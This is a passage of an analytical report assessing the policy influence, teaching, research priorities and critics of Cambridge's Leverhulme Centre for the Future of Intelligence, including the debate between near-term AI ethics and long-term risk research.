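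At the United Nations' AI for Good summit in 2018, CFI researchers led one of four tracks, on trust in AI. Cambridge goes much further, concluding that CFI research "set the agenda for discussion among all UN stakeholders" in AI policy. The supporting source is a web page listing who led each track. Leading a track shows that the organisers respected the centre, but the page gives no evidence that any UN agency changed what it did.

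The Vatican claim is even weaker. Researchers from a Vatican working group on robotics cited CFI's work in two footnotes of a comment article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which discussed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles. The footnotes are in the article, not in the Rome Call. These are ordinary academic citations, and they would hardly count as policy influence if the researchers had not worked for the Vatican.

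Cambridge also credits CFI with influencing two documents for the AI industry. One is an ethics framework for start-ups from Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency. The other is OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which set out how the company meant to develop very capable AI. In both cases, Cambridge cites the document itself but no one from the organisation that wrote it who could confirm the influence.

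The argument that CFI influenced OpenAI's Charter is that the Charter mentions the danger of competitive races, which the race paper had also warned of, and that OpenAI staff had met CFI researchers at a workshop in Oxford that February. This evidence is compatible with influence, but equally with people in a small field sharing a worry, especially as the Charter came out only two months after the workshop. A draft of the Charter from before February, or a statement from someone who helped write it, could settle the matter. Cambridge had testimonials about the Animal-AI arena from two other companies, so the absence of one from OpenAI is noticeable.

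Cambridge says that CFI hosted the workshop and that it brought together experts on AI and security. *Existential Risk*, a separate University of Cambridge case study for CSER, describes a workshop that CSER organised with the Future of Humanity Institute and that led to a well-known 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The study gives no date or place for this workshop, which may have been a different event. If it was the same one, Cambridge has given two accounts of who ran it.

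According to the summary of CFI's case study, CFI's research contributed to strategies published by the American government and the European Union, but the section on impact mentions neither. The nearest matches are in CSER's study, which claims a significant influence on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and notes that a report from a partnership led by American security agencies cited the malicious-use report. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh are listed as staff in both studies. Unless further evidence turns up, it is safest to disregard the American and European claims when judging CFI.

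### Policy work since 2021

No comparable file exists yet for later years. The next REF will cover impact from 2021 to 2028, according to the University of St Andrews, so Cambridge has not yet had to collect testimonials for publication. The evidence for those years is so far mostly events, submissions and job titles.

Two of the submissions state that they are on behalf of CSER. Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas helped to write *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, on how to define and classify extreme risks, for a parliamentary inquiry. They and Ó hÉigeartaigh also signed *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021), a response to the Cabinet Office's consultation on a national resilience strategy. The submissions show that people from the joint programme were advising the government, but not that the government took the advice.

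The joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, lists getting policies put into practice as one of its three aims, but its general description does not name any that it has achieved. In an article for the University of Cambridge, apparently about the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the meeting a promising start and urged governments to keep up the momentum. Experts routinely comment on summits, so the article is not evidence of who shaped this one.

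Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, is closer to Price's 2016 idea than the CDEI was, because it concentrates on the risks of increasingly capable AI. The government created it in 2023, too late for the case study to cover it. Ministers moved it and other functions to the Cabinet Office in the reorganisation of July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Price gave his evidence seven years before the institute existed, but its resemblance to his idea is no better proof of influence than the resemblance between the race paper and OpenAI's Charter.

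CFI's link to European law is through one person, Christoph Winter. He was legal adviser to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to his speaker's biography for the talk *Law-Following AI*. The code helps companies that build large, general models to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSaP, a Cambridge network that connects researchers with policymakers, lists Winter as a member of CFI. But he is also an assistant professor of law at Cambridge and the founding director of the Institute for Law & AI, a separate research organisation. Either position would explain the appointment at least as well as his CFI membership.

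CFI's most visible recent work on governance, done in partnership with Winter's institute, concerns "law-following AI". The idea is to design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If a company told such an agent to raise its profits, and the agent found that the easiest way was to fix prices with a competitor, it would look for another way. Supporters also want governments to require this design in certain settings.

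A law-following AI agent has to judge whether an action is likely to be illegal before it acts, even when human lawyers might disagree. Its designers have to decide which laws it should follow and how strictly, and legislators have to decide where to make law-following compulsory. These were among the questions for a workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, in June 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*.

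CFI co-hosted that meeting, which the organisers planned for about 100 people. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller meeting CFI supported in August 2025 drew more than forty scholars. The growth suggests that CFI is helping to build a new research field, which was part of its original mission. So far the work has produced scholarship, and any effect on legislation would come later.

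### Teaching and former staff

CFI can also have influence through the people it trains. Its part-time master's degree in AI ethics took its first students in October 2021. Cambridge presented it as the first British master's degree in the responsible use of AI, according to *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* in Varsity, the university's student newspaper. Students take online classes over two years and come to Cambridge for intensive residential weeks. The subjects include machine learning, engineering, law, philosophy and race theory.

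Cave said that he wanted to reach developers, policymakers and businesspeople who were already making decisions about AI, and that many of AI's risks, such as bias and injustice, were "much more immediate than a robot revolt". The course therefore spreads CFI's work on ethics more than its work on extreme risks. A graduate who runs procurement for a hospital or a police force could have more practical effect than a well-cited paper. To check this, someone would have to count the graduates, follow their careers and ask what they did differently because of the course.

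Whittlestone left CFI in 2021 and went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. Maas, another former CFI researcher, co-wrote the proceedings of the first law-following AI workshop. Both have continued the kind of work they did in Cambridge. This is some evidence that the centre helped people build careers in AI governance, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped in 2015, though some of the credit for both belongs to CSER.

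## Between AI ethics and existential risk: the centre's position and its critics

CFI's master's course deals mostly with ethics, while Whittlestone left to work on extreme risks. The centre's published argument for keeping the two kinds of work together is Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a two-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to CSER, the journal, which was then new, invited them to write it.

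Researchers at the centre thought that the field had split into a near-term and a long-term community, and that each had reasons to pay attention to the other. In their view, today's policies, collaborations and lines of research could change how the later risks turn out, and people dealing with present harms could use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency planning.

Suppose a government sets up an inspectorate for hiring software. It has to decide what the inspectors may demand to see, whom to employ and what companies must disclose. If far more dangerous systems appear ten years later, the same inspectorate may have to deal with them, with whatever powers it was given at the start. If the two communities plan separately, the people who worry about those systems will have no say in how the inspectorate is designed.

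The reviewer whose 2020 survey for donors reported that CFI ranked third by citations had doubts about the article in 2019. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had counted unemployment and self-driving cars as long-term issues, then found that long-term issues had much in common with short-term ones. The reviewer thought this was true only because unemployment and self-driving cars are also short-term issues, and saw no compelling link to existential risk. The reviewer added that, read more kindly, the article was trying to make the two camps allies rather than prove that they already were. The criticism of the examples is fair, but it does less to weaken the point about institutions. However, how much today's institutions will matter for extreme risks is still a guess.

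### Four questions instead of one

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone of CFI objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that writers used them to mean several things at once. One careers guide, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. They replaced the two labels with four scales. The questions in the table are adapted from examples in their paper.

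| Scale | From | To | A question and its place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Present AI | Much more advanced AI | What problems will come from AI that is better than today's but far short of superintelligence? (middle) |
| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future | How will AI that depends on personal data change what people expect of privacy in the long run? (far end) |
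| Certainty | Well understood | Speculative | Do predictive-policing programs treat some groups unfairly? (well-understood end) |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Only the largest effects | Could advanced AI threaten humanity's existence? (largest effects) |

The scales are most useful for questions that the old labels handle badly, such as whether biased algorithms already in use could make inequality permanent. The technology exists now, but its effects might last for generations, and nobody knows how likely or how large they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because neither camp regarded them as its own. They classified most of their own research as belonging to this area. They also placed CFI across a much wider range of capabilities and impacts than AI Now, a New York institute that studied the immediate effects of present systems. Whittlestone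 was describing her own employer, but the centre's programmes support her description.

The donors' reviewer was not convinced by this paper either, arguing that labels exist to summarise and that they had never seen any confusion that the four scales would clear up. Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example was a 2016 dispute in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey showing that few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The reviewer argued that Etzioni would have understood Bostrom better by simply thinking of him as a long-term thinker.

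The reviewer was right about Etzioni but less persuasive about inequality, which the review said everyone would class as a short-term concern. Sorting the question of inequality by the technology involved hides that it is about lasting effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to this kind of sorting. They accepted that their four scales are related, since anyone who studies the largest effects usually has to tolerate speculation. But the scales do not always vary together, so two labels are not enough.

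*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from the Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative, suggests studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead as a compromise. This is a response to the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can see them it is often too late to change them. Effects 5 to 15 years away are supposed to be close enough to predict and far enough away to alter. But AI now changes so fast that the far end of that range is probably as speculative as anything the long-term camp discusses.

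### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest responses came from researchers whose work the letter had cited.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She and her three co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that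 cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blamed the harms on people and companies using automated systems now, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

The dispute partly supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because the two sides wanted some of the same policies. But it also shows how little such agreement can achieve, since the critics agreed about watermarks and were still just as offended by the letter's account of what AI is and whose problems come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone had hoped that people would understand each other better if they stated their assumptions openly, but the hostility continued in 2023 even though both sides stated theirs very openly.

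In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, someone who fears biased software and someone who fears human extinction from AI could both support outside inspections of AI companies without agreeing on which danger is worse.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, revised September 2024) lists several joint efforts of this kind, including open letters in favour of covering general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, restricting deepfakes made without consent, and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. It also reports that the perceived conflict was still affecting how much people working on AI trusted one another.

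A year later the two sides still disagreed strongly about priorities. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepted that near-term and long-term research could in theory inform each other, but argued that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as one side's method makes extinction outweigh everything else. The two sides have worked together on particular policies, but there is little sign that they have settled their main disagreement.

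It is hard to find evidence that CFI helped bring the two sides together, though people connected with it repeatedly called for a truce. Of the eleven works that Bristow and colleagues cite as calls for more nuance or common ground, at least three have authors with links to CFI: the 2019 article, Stix and Maas's paper, and a note by Ó hÉigeartaigh from July 2023. That October, *Nature* published a one-page piece by Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who has directed CSER. Its title, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*, reflects the bridging position that governance should address both present and long-term risks. But Bristow and colleagues do not credit CFI with any of the practical cooperation they describe.

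CFI may have done more to bring people together internally. Bristow and colleagues recommend institutions in which different teams take responsibility for different concerns, and CFI is organised in roughly this way. Whittlestone, who later worked on extreme risks, and Dihal, who studies how culture shapes ideas of AI, worked together on its roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation. This shows that such people can cooperate when they share an employer, though it would be a stronger example if they had come from rival institutions.

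### Distance from technical alignment

The clearest outside comment on CFI's priorities comes from the same donors' reviewer, whose 2020 survey of safety research described the centre's work as "mainly on near-term issues but also some long-term". The reviewer summarised the eight CFI papers that seemed most relevant to AI safety, tagging five as near-term AI, two as strategy and one, on the Animal-AI tests, as miscellaneous. None got a tag for a technical alignment topic, such as teaching AI systems human values. Because the reviewer had left out the less relevant papers, CFI's whole output would probably have looked even less focused on alignment.

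The survey was one person's reading of one year's papers. The reviewer ignored policy work and outreach, which are harder to measure, and called the tags unscientific. The survey also listed each paper under its first author's organisation, so Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper was listed under Oxford. The "near-term" label also partly reflected the reviewer's view of what deserved donors' money. In 2018 the reviewer had written that work on bias, unemployment and self-driving cars was not worth supporting unless it also helped to make more general AI safe.

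Much depends on how a paper is tagged. One of the five tagged as near-term is about people who supervise automated systems. If a system is nearly always right, its supervisor stops checking and simply clicks "confirm". This problem gets worse as AI improves, so it matters at least as much for advanced systems as for simple ones.

The 2019 and 2021 surveys add little. In 2019 the reviewer described CFI in almost the same words but tagged only one of its three papers as short-term. The reviewer called that paper, on conflicting principles, a big improvement on the typical article about the subject. In 2021 CFI seems to have had no entry of its own. A paper by Cave and others on using AI ethically against Covid-19 appeared under miscellaneous research, credited to CSER, and the reviewer found it unconvincing. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but in both years when CFI had an entry,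 the reviewer thought it worked mainly on near-term issues.

CFI's defenders could reply that nobody promised it would be an alignment laboratory. The 2015 press release described work on both short-term and long-term questions, and Russell's centre at Berkeley, which led one of the spokes, did technical research on how machines could learn what people want. The reviewer assessed that centre separately, so the partnership did more alignment research than the entry for CFI suggests. But other funders paid for most of this research, and Russell would surely have done such work without Leverhulme.

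CFI's later work on evaluation is a better reply. Developers and regulators need to know what a system can do before they can judge whether it is safe, and Hernández-Orallo's group has made real progress on measuring this. But measuring a system's abilities does not make it do what its users intend. The reviewer's description was accurate in 2020, and it is still broadly accurate if "safety" means technical alignment. Whether it counts as a criticism depends on what one wanted the centre to be, and a donor who wanted research on training methods would have had good reason to fund another group.

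### Too many subjects

Critics could also argue that CFI spreads itself too thinly, though no named critic seems to have done so in print. The centre's own list of topics runs from automated warfare to feminist AI. A small centre that also studies consciousness, geopolitics, discrimination and animal minds may not have enough people on any of these topics to do lasting work.

The case for breadth is that AI affects all these things at once. A program that helps the police predict crime raises questions for statisticians, lawyers and historians of race, and a centre that employed only one of these groups would miss much of the problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument about neglected questions also favours breadth, since a centre devoted to one camp's concerns is unlikely to notice questions that neither camp studies.

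The citation ranking is inconclusive. CFI came third even though the count left out much of its work, which suggests that breadth had not ruined its research on strategy and governance. The Future of Humanity Institute, which came first by a long way, also covered many subjects. In 2020 its researchers wrote about digital minds, the origin of life, antitrust law and a proposal that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with humanity, but nearly all of that work was about humanity's long-term future. Covering many subjects may do little harm if the researchers share a question, but CFI's "opportunities and challenges of AI" is a very loose one.

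One could test whether breadth has reduced CFI's results by comparing each programme's spending and staff with what it produced, and doing the same for a more specialised centre of similar size. Counting the papers with authors from two or more CFI programmes would also show whether the breadth is producing the mixture of disciplines that the founders wanted. If there are few, CFI is closer to five small centres with shared administration, each of which might do as well or better alone. CFI does not appear to publish the spending figures, but anyone with a list of its papers and staff could count the joint papers.

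The evidence so far is mixed. The general scales for AI came from one group working on one problem for years, as a specialised centre would have done. In policy, the evidence is strongest for CFI's influence on two bodies concerned with data and AI ethics, and much weaker for its claimed influence on OpenAI, Singapore and the United Nations. A centre that tried to influence too many institutions at once might leave such uneven evidence, but so might any university choosing examples for an impact case study.

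### Drift from the 2015 aims

The complaint that CFI has drifted has no named source either. It rests on comparing Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement that long-term safety would be "at its core" with the centre today, where one programme in five has this as its stated aim and the new executive director's background is in inclusive AI governance.

The timing counts against a gradual slide. By 2019, about three years after CFI opened, the donors' reviewer already described its work as mainly near-term. Price was still academic director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing papers with Cave. If the centre moved away from its core, it did so early and under its founders. More likely, CFI was always the general centre described in the press release, and Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed the part that would interest readers who cared about AI risk. Those readers still have some reason to feel disappointed, because he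 was a founder and they had no grounds to discount what he told them.

Another defence of CFI is the bridging argument that, if present policies shape long-term outcomes, a project on fair algorithms can also be work on long-term safety. On its own, this argument would justify almost any change of direction, so it is convincing only when researchers explain how a particular project could affect much more advanced systems. The work on law-following AI meets this standard, because an agent that refuses illegal orders would be useful now and much more so if agents became very powerful. The research on pictures of white robots has a weaker claim, because it is mainly about harms to people of colour and not about extreme risks.

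### Objections from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics have made many objections to talk of long-term risk and to its funders. The objections below are general and do not target CFI or its authors, but they are relevant to the centre because it hosts some research on long-term risk and receives some of the funding for it.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp give the fullest version. Their main target is longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion future people would live if humanity survived. By a simple calculation, the action is worth 1% of a trillion lives, or 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive today, so it would outweigh any hospital or civil-rights law. Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is only an opinion about an event that has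 never happened, and that rights and dignity do not belong in such a calculation.

This is a serious objection to the calculation, but one can worry about extinction without it. Anyone who thinks AI has a fair chance of killing the people now alive has reason enough to act, without counting future people. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people who worry about the long term to take present problems more seriously, and did not ask anyone to rank extinction above present harms.

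Loi and colleagues even make a similar argument, suggesting that human rights violations could weaken democracy, and that weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, which could leave them unable to deal with threats to civilisation. They think longtermists neglect this danger because a long chain of causes is harder to model than a machine that escapes control. If they are right, CFI's research on justice and democracy also addresses long-term risk.

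Another objection is that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Bristow and colleagues argue that it makes the companies' products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Some ethics researchers would like those who warn of extinction to admit this, even if the risk is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh has come close to doing so by complaining, with his co-author, that American companies gain from talk of a race with China.

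The objection about funding is the hardest for CFI to dismiss. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, and they think this much funding crowds out other concerns. People on the alignment side dispute that this imbalance exists. Open Philanthropy has also funded CFI's project on testing AI agents, but this is weak evidence of outside control because Hernández-Orallo was working on how to test AI long before then. The objection will be stronger once the core grant ends and the programmes on justice and culture have to find their own funders.
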